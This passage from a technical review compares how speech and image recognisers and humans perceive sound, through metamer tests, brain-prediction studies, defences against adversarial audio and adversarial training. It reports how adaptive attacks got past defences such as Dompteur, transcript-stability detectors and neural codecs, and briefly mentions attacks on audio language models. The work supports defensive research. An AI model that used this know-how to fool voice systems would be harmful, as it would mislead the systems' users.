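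People's failure to recognise the metamers might also depend on the search used to find them. A network's metamers always include the original recording and probably many other sounds that people would recognise, but a search that starts from noise may find unusually strange ones. The result would still hold, because every metamer of a network with human-like invariances should be recognisable, and the search found many that were not. However, such a search could exaggerate the differences between networks, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge.

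Some evidence from images suggests that the search method affects how recognisable the results are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes another way to find images to which a network is invariant. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images differed more from the originals. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a network has an invariance people lack, but it doesn't show what share of the network's invariances people lack.

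Feather and colleagues also added a preference for smooth images to the search on one image network. People recognised the resulting metamers somewhat better, though still much less well than natural pictures. With such a preference, a metamer may resemble a natural image because of the search rather than the network. This would hide the fault that the test is meant to reveal, so the researchers left such preferences out of their main experiments.

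### Networks that learn without labels

Supervised training, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, is a possible cause of the problem. It rewards the network only for keeping information that helps separate the labels. People learn to see and hear with far fewer labels.

Feather and colleagues tested this idea on four self-supervised image networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture. The networks' metamers failed in much the same way. Some metamers from intermediate stages were easier to recognise, but people's scores again approached chance on those from the final stages.

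This result may not extend to speech. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are trained to predict hidden stretches of sound, which may require them to keep details that an image network trained on crops can discard. If so, people should recognise metamers of these models more easily than those of a recogniser trained only to output text.

Feather and colleagues also tested image networks trained on much larger collections of pictures, or on pictures altered to make the networks rely on shape instead of texture, but the metamers remained unrecognisable. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable for both image and sound networks, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural recordings.

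### Playing one model's metamers to another

If people can't recognise a network's metamers, the network may be ignoring information that recognition systems in general don't need, or information that only this network ignores. Feather and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by testing each network's metamers on all the other networks.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard image network. Audio networks recognised each other's metamers somewhat better, perhaps because they all had the same cochleagram stage. Across 144 stages of the audio networks, the better other networks recognised a stage's metamers, the better people tended to recognise them. The image networks showed the same strong relationship.

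This suggests that individual networks have their own quirks. Any system that recognises words has to ignore differences between speakers' voices, so other networks should still recognise a metamer that differs from the original only in ways like this. When they don't, the network it came from must have ignored something that the others use. Feather and colleagues call this an idiosyncratic invariance. The evidence is stronger because the 17 audio networks were all versions of the same two designs, so one might have expected them to share most of their invariances.

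Suppose speech contains three equally good clues to a certain word. One network learns to use the first and second, another learns to use the second and third, and people use all three. A metamer of the first network must contain the first two clues, but the search leaves the third as random noise. The second network then gets one good clue and one meaningless one, while a person gets two good clues and one meaningless one. The second network and the person may both fail to recognise the word, although both networks recognise natural speech well. Real networks have far more clues to choose from, and the researchers note that training picks one of many solutions that would fit the training data equally well.

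People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, in which case the metamers would not reveal a difference between humans and machines. Nobody can check this directly, because building a metamer for a person would require detailed access to that person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to the networks made these invariances much less severe, so a system can recognise words or objects without having so many.

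They also suggest a more basic difference. The brain may recognise a word without ever discarding the speaker's voice, by representing the two separately so that each can vary without affecting the other. Training a network only to recognise words does not encourage this separation, but training it to identify speakers as well might.

### Metamers of several models at once

If each network has its own quirks, a metamer that matches several networks at once should be easier for others to recognise. For networks A and B, it must belong to both sets of metamers:

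M_A(x) ∩ M_B(x)

Matching a sound inside two networks at once rules out changes that affect only one of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with images, switching the search from one network to the next every few steps.

The results depended on the type of network. Metamers matched to four convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, remained recognisable at late stages. The researchers report that other networks recognised an average of 42% of late-stage metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. Late-stage metamers matched to four transformers, which can relate any part of a picture to any other, were not recognisable. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still recognised them poorly.

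The theory of quirks predicts the improvement for convolutional networks, but a simpler explanation is possible. Matching four networks imposes more conditions than matching one, and with enough conditions any metamer has to resemble the original. The transformer results are evidence against this explanation, because matching four transformers also added conditions but helped much less. The comparison with single networks is also imperfect, because the single convolutional network had a different design from the four in the group.

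Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers of convolutional networks as more human-like, but they relied on other networks, image-quality formulas and their own impressions, and did not test people. Feather and colleagues' results give some reason to trust other networks as stand-ins for people, but the natural-looking pictures from the adversarially trained transformers may be an exception, because a person might recognise them easily.

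*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) provides separate evidence that what models share is closer to human perception. Across 162 image models, the more a model's internal dimensions resembled those of other models, the better they predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys (0.74).

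### Audio models that predict brain activity

Studies that compare audio models with the brain seem to contradict the metamer results. In a typical study, people listen to sounds in a scanner that measures blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The researchers feed the same sounds to a model and look for weights that turn its activations into each voxel's response:

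predicted response to sound x = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

They choose the weights using some of the sounds and test the predictions on the rest.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, compared nine public models and ten of their own in this way. Most predicted activity in the auditory cortex better than a standard model built from hand-designed filters. The middle stages of a network best predicted the primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears first reach the cortex, and deeper stages best predicted the regions around it. Their own models used the same two designs as the metamer study. Models trained to recognise speech in noise predicted brain activity better than those trained on speech in quiet, and the best overall had been trained on several tasks at once.

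Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, extended the comparison to 36 models, including newer self-supervised ones, which predicted brain activity better than the older models. Across all 36, a model's average performance on six listening tasks correlated at about 0.9 with how well it predicted brain activity, in each of two groups of listeners. Without a few models that performed badly on the tasks, the correlation was still about 0.7. One model also became more similar to the brain during training, although it was not trained on brain data.

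The relationship was much weaker for speech. Once the weakest models were left out, a model's score on spoken commands correlated at only about 0.2 with how well it predicted brain activity. A model trained only on clean speech did considerably worse than the same model trained only on music. Pepino and colleagues point out that the scanner data covered 165 everyday sounds, many of them not speech, which may favour models trained on varied recordings.

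Studies of speech also find a correspondence. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, the layers of speech networks tracked activity from the auditory nerve to the speech cortex. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used electrical activity recorded from the surface of the brain while people listened to natural speech. All of Whisper's layers predicted the recordings, and the middle layers predicted them best.

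### Good predictions and unrecognisable metamers

Feather and colleagues compared the two tests across their 17 audio networks. For each network, they took the stage that best predicted responses in the auditory cortex and measured how well people recognised metamers from that stage. The correlation was −0.06, so how well a network predicted brain responses gave no indication of how recognisable its metamers were. In the region most responsive to speech, the correlation was 0.58. This was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but 17 networks are too few to rule out a real relationship there.

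A model can predict brain responses well but do badly on the metamer test because the predictions are tested on natural sounds, and metamers are not natural. Suppose two properties of sound, u and v, have a correlation of 0.95 in everyday recordings. If the model computes only u and a voxel responds only to v, the model will still explain about 90% of the variation in the voxel's response (0.95² ≈ 0.90). A metamer has to match the recording's u but can have any v, so the voxel may respond quite differently to the two sounds even though the model predicts the same response to both.

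The same reasoning shows what a failed metamer test implies. If the weighted sum gave the right response for every possible sound, two sounds with the same activations would have to produce the same response in the brain:

a(x′) = a(x), so w · a(x′) = w · a(x)

When people recognise a word in the recording but not in its metamer, either the predictions fail for the metamer or the measured response doesn't distinguish one word from another. The second explanation is quite likely with this kind of scanner. The studies by Tuckute, Pepino and their colleagues reduced each voxel's response to a single number for each two-second sound, and the sounds included speech, music, animals and machines. A model could predict much of that activity by separating speech from music, even if it couldn't distinguish any two words.

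Pepino and colleagues mention another weakness. The weighted sum can give no weight to activations that correspond to nothing in the brain, so a model with many of them can still score well. This helps to explain how a model can predict brain responses but still be easily fooled by perturbations. It doesn't explain unrecognisable metamers, because a metamer also matches the activations that do help predict brain responses.

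A recent vision study shows how far models fitted to the same brain data can diverge. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict activity in two visual areas of eight people's brains. The researchers then built images that kept one family's predicted responses nearly unchanged and gave them to the other families. On a scale where 0 means no change in the predicted response and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated pictures, the change averaged 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. When two predictions for the same image conflict, at least one is wrong, so some of these models must be wrong about how the brain would respond to the synthetic images, however well they predict its response to photographs.

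## Defences, and what they show about the features a recogniser uses

Most defences against adversarial audio remove or change part of the sound before the recogniser transcribes it, so each one also tests which features the recogniser uses. If removing part of the sound stops attacks from working, the attacks probably relied on that part. The recogniser's accuracy on normal speech with the same part removed shows how much it uses that part to recognise words.

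The first inference holds only if the attacker has adjusted to the defence. A perturbation is finely tuned, so almost any unexpected change to the sound can spoil it without changing the features it exploited. Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence.

### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to stop every attack. They wanted attacks to become audible, and built a version of Kaldi called Dompteur that discards what people can't hear. It calculates the hearing threshold, including masking, for each moment and frequency, and multiplies the spectrum at that point by

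mask = 0 if level ≤ threshold + margin, otherwise 1

With a margin of 0 dB, the filter removes only sound that is inaudible according to the formulas. In the earlier example, where a loud tone raised the threshold at 1,170 Hz to about 59 dB, the filter would delete a 50 dB tone and keep one at 65 dB. With a margin of 12 dB, it would delete the 65 dB tone too, even though people could hear it.

Dompteur also filters out frequencies outside the main range of speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues put that range at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, but chose wider limits of 200 and 7,000 Hz because these gave the fewest errors. These limits alone lowered Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%.

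A model trained on filtered speech also learned to recognise words without the inaudible parts. Its error rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% when the researchers switched the threshold filter off, whereas the original Kaldi had become much worse when they switched it on.

For the adaptive attack, the researchers extended Schönherr and colleagues' method so that the search accounted for both filters. They tried to make the recogniser transcribe each of 50 recordings as one fixed sentence, and for each recording they kept the successful version with the least noise.

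| Version of the recogniser | Word error rate on normal speech | Successful attacks | Average segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation not hidden | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
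| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Attacks on Dompteur still worked, but they needed more noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that the noise rose by an average of 24.33 dB between hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur with a margin of 12 dB. That figure comes from two successful attacks, and at that margin the filter also removes a good deal of audible sound. A margin of 0 dB is the fair test of removing what people can't hear. With it, every attack succeeded and the noise rose by about 5 dB. For commands hidden in music, these attacks needed slightly less noise than unhidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

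When the researchers ran the original masked attack on Dompteur, it never succeeded, because the filter deleted the hidden sound it relied on. The adaptive attack used audible sound instead. Limiting the frequency band did not stop attacks either. In a separate test without the threshold filter, attacks succeeded on 12 of 20 recordings even in the narrowest band tested, 500 to 3,000 Hz, at about the same signal-to-noise ratio as in wider bands.

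To check that people noticed the difference, the researchers recruited 355 listeners online. Each rated the sound quality of clean recordings, attacks on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on three versions of Dompteur and a deliberately degraded copy. Which version people heard explained about 82% of the variation in their ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The clean and degraded copies raise these figures because people would rate those two very differently whatever they thought of the attacks. The researchers conclude that listeners can easily tell attacks on Dompteur from both clean recordings and attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

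The listeners judged the quality of the audio rather than its words, so the test shows that the noise became obvious but not that it came to resemble the attacker's sentence. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe that resemblance as the ultimate goal, because a recogniser that used the same features as people should be fooled only by sounds that also fool people.

### Front ends modelled on hearing

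Shah and Raj replaced the usual log-mel features with several alternatives and trained a new recogniser on each. Some used gammatone filters, which match the shape of the ear's filters more closely than mel filters do. Others deleted masked frequencies, much as Dompteur does. A third kind imitated lateral suppression, in which sound at one frequency weakens the auditory system's response to nearby frequencies. It subtracted a wide gammatone filter from a narrow one at the same frequency, so that energy at neighbouring frequencies lowered the output.

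The researchers then ran Qin and colleagues' masked attack on ten recordings. In the last column of the table, lower figures mean more successful attacks.

| Front end | Word error rate on clean speech | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack | Word error rate against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.6% |
| Log spectrum, no filter bank | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.7% |
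| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.2% |
| Spectrum with masking | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.1% |
| Gammatone with masking | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.4% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.0% |

Every alternative to log-mel features forced the attack to add more noise, while accuracy fell little or not at all. The difference of gammatones required the most, with about 19 times as much noise energy as log-mel, but the attack still produced its exact target text every time.

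It is less clear that resemblance to hearing was the reason. The plain log spectrum imitates the ear less than log-mel features do, yet it was about as hard to attack as the gammatone filters. In untargeted attacks, only the difference of gammatones did better than the plain log spectrum, and both front ends with masking did much worse. On ordinary noise, the error rate of the spectrum with masking rose by 26.8 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for log-mel. People cope well with noise, so making a recogniser's features more human should have helped there.

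Shah and Raj also suspect that the high error rate for the masked spectrum, 19.1%, has a technical cause. Masking switches off parts of the sound abruptly, which may have made it harder for the search to find small changes that would help.

Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) imitated a later stage of hearing in *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*. They added 48 filters to a wake-word detector, the part of a voice assistant that listens for its name. The filters are based on the responses of neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, and each responds to energy that moves through time and frequency in a particular way, as it does in speech. On clean sound, at one false alarm every ten hours, the network with the filters missed 10% of wake words and the ordinary network missed 7%. At one false alarm an hour, both missed 5%.

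The researchers then built universal perturbations with white-box access to each network. At equal distortion, these always reduced the cortical network's accuracy less than the ordinary network's. Perturbations for the ordinary network were fairly steady, while those for the cortical network pulsed and swept through frequencies, as speech does. This hints that the filters pushed attacks towards patterns that matter in speech. But the perturbations still sounded like a hissing consonant, and people could hear them even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, while easily understanding the speech.

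Pizarro and colleagues assumed that perturbations vary faster than speech. Besides the 7,000 Hz filter described earlier, they tried slow feature analysis, which finds the combination of neighbouring samples that changes least over time. They applied it to only two samples at a time, so "slow" here means slow compared with the sampling rate, not with syllables. On spoken digits, this method alone raised the error rate on clean speech from 0.79% to 2.28%, and the error rate against the attacker's text from 10.5% to 43.5%. Combining it with the frequency filter gave error rates of 2.21% and 94.1%, so the attack almost always failed. The team did not test adaptive attacks. Given how easily attacks on Dompteur moved into a narrower band, the 94.1% may be due more to the attack than to the recogniser's features.

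### Where perturbations stand out

A detector tries to flag attacks without changing the sound. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, trained small networks to do this with different sets of filters. Besides the usual mel filters, which are narrowest at low frequencies, they tried filters of equal width and a reversed set with fine detail at high frequencies.

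Each detection score below is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The sentence attacks are Carlini and Wagner's attacks on DeepSpeech, and the command attacks use Alzantot and colleagues' method.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mel | Equal width | Reversed mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence attacks | Sentence attacks | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
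| Sentence attacks | Command attacks | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Command attacks | Sentence attacks | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Command attacks | Command attacks | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All the filters worked well when the detector was tested on the kind of attack it was trained on. When it was trained on one kind and tested on another, fine detail at high frequencies helped a great deal, and it helped somewhat when the two kinds were swapped. Nielsen and Tan explain that speech has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation stands out more there. Detection was also easier in the gaps between words, which fits Vadillo and Santana's finding that perturbations stand out most against a quiet background.

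This suggests that perturbations put a noticeable share of their energy where speech is weak and human hearing is coarse. They don't always need to, since Eisenhofer and colleagues' attacks often worked with nothing above 3,000 Hz. Limiting only the size of a perturbation does nothing to keep it out of the high frequencies, but an attacker who knew about the detector would have a reason to avoid them. Nielsen and Tan used existing collections of attacks, none of which were designed to evade detection.

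### Checking whether a transcript is stable

Other detectors rely on how fragile perturbations are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, had a recogniser transcribe the first part of a recording on its own, and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. The two nearly match for normal speech, but the first part of an attacked recording often gives nonsense on its own, because the perturbation was built to work as a whole. The detection score was about 0.93 on two speech collections.

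Yang and colleagues tested their detector against several adaptive attacks. It scored only 0.61 against an attacker who knew where it would cut the recording, but 0.79 to 0.89 when it cut at random, and they concluded that it could resist such attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned this with a better-designed attack that fooled both the recogniser and the randomised detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB. Unstable transcripts were evidently a side effect of how earlier attacks worked, not a sign that recognisers treat false speech differently from real speech. A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still lists the method among defences for recognisers.

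*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects attacks by comparing the transcript of a recording with that of an altered copy. Against attacks that ignored the defence, almost any alteration worked, and several detected every targeted attack. Against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, the alterations differed sharply in how well they worked. Filtering, coarser rounding and a lower sampling rate all failed against adaptive perturbations whose peak amplitude was at most about 2% of the recording's.

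Two alterations held up much better. One reduced the sound to a mel spectrum and rebuilt a waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding, kept only a description of the vocal tract's resonances and replaced the vibration of the voice with noise. When the perturbations peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak, the detection scores were still 0.97 and 0.94 respectively. The attack overcame these defences only when the perturbations peaked at 18% and 15%, more than 25 times the level needed to fool the unprotected recogniser. Hussain and colleagues argue that perturbations have to change the phonetic content of the sound to survive such rebuilding.

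That may not be evidence of features shared with people, because the attack had to make two quite different waveforms give the same false transcript, which is hard whatever features the recogniser uses. DeepSpeech already reduces its input to a mel-based summary, so the mel version removed little that the recogniser could have used. Hussain and colleagues note that errors in rebuilding the audio changed the features DeepSpeech received. Their usual search method also failed for these two alterations and had to be replaced, so a still better search might succeed with less noise.

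### Adding noise and rebuilding speech

Randomised smoothing adds different white noise to each of several copies of a recording, transcribes the copies and combines the transcripts. If the noise is much stronger than the perturbation, noisy copies of the clean and attacked recordings are hard to tell apart, so the recogniser should output much the same text for both.

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted randomized smoothing to whole sentences. A hundred noisy copies of a sentence typically give a hundred different transcripts, so a simple vote between transcripts doesn't work. Olivier and Raj voted word by word instead, and trained one recogniser on noisy speech. With 16 copies, its word error rate was 9% at the lower of two noise levels and 12% at the higher, compared with 9.7% for the original recogniser without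 noise. A stronger recogniser without the extra training went from 5.7% without noise to 8.1% at the lower level and 15% at the higher, even though they filtered out some of the added noise.

The defence held up against adaptive attacks. To produce even part of the target sentence, perturbations had to be ten times larger. The mathematical argument for smoothing can't explain this. With noise of standard deviation σ in every sample, the best possible test for telling the two sets of noisy copies apart is right in a proportion

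Z(|δ| / 2σ)

of cases, where Z gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If |δ|, the length of the whole perturbation as a vector, equals σ, the proportion is already 69%. But three seconds of noise contain 48,000 samples, so such a perturbation has 48,000 times less energy than the noise, a gap of about 47 dB. With noise 15 dB below the speech, that means a signal-to-noise ratio of 62 dB, while attacks on the unprotected recogniser already need 30 to 40 dB. The argument therefore covers only perturbations too weak to matter.

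In practice, smoothing more likely helps by drowning out faint patterns and forcing the recogniser to use features that survive a hiss, like many of those people use. StableToken's failure showed that tolerating noise is not enough by itself. Smoothing also adds new noise every time, which an attacker cannot predict.

Generative models can go further and rebuild the speech. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) describes AudioPure, which adds a little noise to cover the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, to recover clean sound. The paper combines AudioPure with a classifier that gives each clip one label. Defences like this are harder to interpret as experiments on features, because the rebuilt sound also depends on what the diffusion model has learned about speech.

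Recent work has focused on neural codecs, networks that compress sound into a short code and rebuild it. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that one such codec stopped almost all of the paper's attacks on audio language models, but warns that adaptive attacks might get past it.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested that possibility on small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. A non-adaptive, untargeted attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. Three neural codecs reduced it to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while MP3 compression reduced it only to 19.6%.

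These codecs describe sound in stages, with each stage correcting the error left by the one before. An intermediate number of stages worked best, because fewer stages made the rebuilt speech too crude to transcribe well and additional stages preserved more of the perturbation. A stronger adaptive attack, which took better account of how the codecs compress sound, largely removed this advantage and showed that a standard adaptive attack had overstated their robustness. The advantage of intermediate settings therefore does not establish that speech and perturbations occupy different levels of detail that the right codec can separate.

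Results are similar in speaker recognition, where a system identifies who is talking. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 ways of altering the input, and adaptive attacks defeated most of them. One method, which compressed the features rather than the waveform, helped when they combined it with adversarial training.

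### How much of the gap lies in the input

Two of these experiments come close to isolating the effect of removing masked sound. Shah and Raj added masking to gammatone features, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the attack from 15.2 to 10.1 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered exactly at the hearing thresholds, which lowered it from 8.7 to 3.4 dB. In both cases, the attack needed a little over three times as much energy.

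The close agreement is partly luck. Shah and Raj used only ten recordings, and the two teams calculated the ratio differently. Eisenhofer and colleagues' figure also compares 37 successes with 50. Measured from the unhidden attack, which succeeded on all 50 recordings, the drop is only 2.4 dB. On this evidence, limiting a recogniser to audible sound blocks attacks hidden in sound that people cannot hear, but makes the recogniser only slightly harder to fool. Most of its excess sensitivity must come from how it uses sound that people can hear.

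The defences that forced attackers to add much more noise also removed or covered audible sound. Dompteur with a 12 dB margin deletes quiet but audible parts of speech, smoothing covers them with hiss, and linear predictive coding discards most of what makes a voice sound natural. Like Abdullah and colleagues' experiments on faint components, these results suggest that recognisers depend on details that people hear but don't need for identifying words. However, some of the extra noise may be needed only because these defences make attacks harder to find.

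The largest figures are also weaker evidence of excess sensitivity than they seem. In the two attacks that succeeded against Dompteur with a 12 dB margin, the perturbation had very roughly 36 times the energy of the speech. Listeners might no longer have understood the original words. If so, the recogniser's failure to transcribe them doesn't show that it is more sensitive than a person.

Limiting the input does even less to reduce excess invariance. If a model treats two audibly different sounds as the same word, deleting the inaudible parts of both will not make it distinguish them. The networks in Feather and colleagues' metamer study already had an input stage modelled on the inner ear, but their late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable to people, so the networks must have lost the relevant information after that input stage.

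## Whether adversarial training makes a model's features more human

Filtering a recogniser's input closes only a small part of the gap between machine and human hearing, so researchers have also tried to change what the model learns. They usually do this with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples labelled with the correct answer. This has made small networks that recognise single words somewhat more human-like, as measured by how well listeners recognise the networks' metamers. But the most robust of these networks are not reliably the most human-like. Nobody appears to have run a similar listening test on an adversarially trained recogniser that transcribes whole sentences.

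### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss low, where the loss rises as the model gives the correct answer y a lower probability:

minimise over θ: average of loss(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training uses the worst version of each recording x that a small perturbation δ can produce:

minimise over θ: average of [highest value of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]

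Adversarial training searches for a perturbation that raises the current model's loss, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct answer to the perturbed recording. It repeats these steps because each adjustment changes which perturbations work.

Nafez and colleagues use a standard approximation to show what this rewards. If ε is the limit on the size of the perturbation, then for small ε

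highest loss ≈ ordinary loss + ε × steepness

where the steepness is how fast the loss can rise as the input changes. Adversarial training therefore penalises a model for being sensitive to small changes of any kind.

Adversarial training can push a model away from non-robust features. In the earlier made-up example, an input consisted of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.03 × y plus random noise, and shifting every number by 0.06 reversed the answer. If training allows shifts of that size, each number's average contribution in the worst case is 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, so the model does best to ignore it. If the input also includes a number equal to 1 × y plus the same kind of noise, that number's worst-case contribution is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the model keeps it. The model becomes harder to fool but less accurate, because this number alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, compared with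 99.9% for the sum of the others.

### A claim from research on images

The idea that adversarial training makes models more human comes from vision research. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that training a model to ignore perturbations that people ignore encourages it to use features like the ones people use.

They tested this by changing one photograph until its activations in a network's last layer before the output matched those of a target photograph. With an ordinary network, the result often still looked like the original, but with an adversarially trained network it came to look like the target. This also worked when they started from random noise, and when the target showed something the network had never been trained to recognise. They concluded that adversarially trained networks have features closer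 to human perception, but they based this on how the pictures looked to them and did not measure whether other people could recognise them.

Their results suggest why training against excess sensitivity might also reduce excess invariance. If a faint change to a hiss makes a network output "hello", the network is too sensitive, because it has reacted to something a person would ignore. It is also too invariant, because it has treated the altered hiss and a real "hello" as the same, though they sound very different to a person. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one input can show either fault, depending on what it is compared with. If a network no longer reacts to faint changes, a search has to alter the hiss much more to match the word, and may end up with something a person can recognise.

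### Why excess invariance can remain

The objective used in adversarial training does not guarantee that a model's features become more human. It trains the model to give the same answer to a recording and to sounds very close to it. It trains the model to separate sounds that are far apart only if the training data includes them with different labels, and a noise that the model classifies as "hello" may be far from every training recording.

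Feather and colleagues express the difference in terms of sets of sounds. For a natural recording of a word, a model is robust to inaudible perturbations if

sounds people cannot tell from the recording ⊆ sounds the model recognises as that word

It passes the metamer test if

sounds that match the recording inside the model ⊆ sounds people recognise as that word

Adversarial training works towards the condition in the first formula, which can hold even if the one in the second does not.

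Adversarial training can even make excess invariance worse, as the earlier results on handwritten digits showed. Tramèr and colleagues found this in models trained to resist only very small perturbations, up to a tenth of the range of pixel values. They blame "overly robust" features, which are hard to disturb and predict the right answer in a particular collection, but do not define the category for a person. If everyone in a collection of spoken commands shouted "stop" and spoke the other words normally, loudness would be such a feature. A model that relied on it would resist faint perturbations but might output "stop" for a slammed door.

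Jacobsen and colleagues trace excess invariance to the usual loss, which doesn't reward a network for using every available clue once a few clues predict the label. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the information the main classifier leaves unused, while training the network to make the second classifier fail. This moves the useful clues into the information the main classifier uses. Their experiments were on images.

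### Training on perturbed waveforms and cochleagrams

Feather and colleagues ran the missing test with people, using both images and sound. For sound, they trained new versions of their two word-recognition networks, adding adversarial perturbations to either the waveform or the cochleagram. As a control, they trained other versions on random perturbations of the same size. Groups of 20 listeners then tried to name the words in the metamers, as in the earlier test.

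| Comparison | Which metamers people recognised better |
|---|---|
| Adversarial waveforms or ordinary training | Adversarial waveforms, for four of five networks |
| Adversarial cochleagrams or ordinary training | Adversarial cochleagrams, for every network |
| Adversarial cochleagrams or adversarial waveforms | Adversarial cochleagrams, in every comparison |
| Adversarial or random perturbations of equal size | Adversarial, in every comparison |

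The benefit came from perturbations aimed at the network's own weaknesses. The random perturbations rule out the possibility that any slight variation in the training sounds would help. Random noise of the same size hardly changes a network's output, so the network has little to learn from it.

Among the waveform-trained networks, only one version of the deeper network failed to improve. Its metamers were no easier to recognise than those of the ordinary version (p = 0.59). Another version of the same network did improve, although its limit on perturbation size, measured the same way, was half as large. A higher limit therefore does not necessarily produce more human-like features.

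Some of the differences in the table are also less certain than others. Cochleagrams had a very clear advantage over ordinary training, with p-values below 0.0001. The weakest comparison between cochleagrams and waveforms had a p-value of about 0.04, as did the weakest comparison between adversarial and random waveforms. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one of 25 comparisons.

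Cochleagrams may work better because distances between them correspond more closely to differences that people hear. But changes to a cochleagram and changes to a waveform can't be matched exactly in size, so the cochleagram perturbations may have been stronger. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Adversarial training also made the metamers easier for other networks to recognise, and the benefit was again larger with cochleagrams. Feather and colleagues conclude that the training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a single network. If it had only replaced them with new ones, the metamers should have stayed as hard for other networks to recognise.

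The improvement was incomplete. Many metamers from late stages remained unrecognisable even after adversarial training, for images as well as sound.

### More robust does not mean more recognisable

If robustness itself made features more human, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this across 17 audio networks, measuring robustness as accuracy on perturbed waveforms divided by accuracy on natural speech. Robustness correlated with how well people recognised metamers from a late stage of the networks, with a coefficient of 0.63 (p = 0.004).

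Most of the correlation between networks' robustness and the recognisability of their metamers came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the others. The adversarially trained networks were more robust and had more recognisable metamers, but among them there was no obvious relationship between the two.

An invented case shows how strong this effect can be. Take 16 networks and give eight of them adversarial training. Suppose that these eight have the top eight ranks for both robustness and recognisability, but that the order within each group is random. The expected rank correlation across all 16 is

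between-group variance / total variance = 16 / 21.25 ≈ 0.75

even though robustness says nothing about recognisability within either group. A correlation of 0.63 is therefore no evidence that a little more robustness brings slightly more human features.

There were too few adversarially trained audio networks to rule out a moderate relationship. The evidence from images is somewhat better. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, which varied widely on both measures, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. This result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.6.

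Feather and colleagues also compared two image networks that were robust without adversarial training. One smoothed its data before shrinking it, to reduce aliasing. The other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their output during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much better, mainly those from its intermediate stages.

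These results suggest that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable through something other than the robustness it produces. Nobody has identified what that is. The training may remove some faint, network-specific patterns whether or not the network scores high on robustness.

### Noise inside an auditory network

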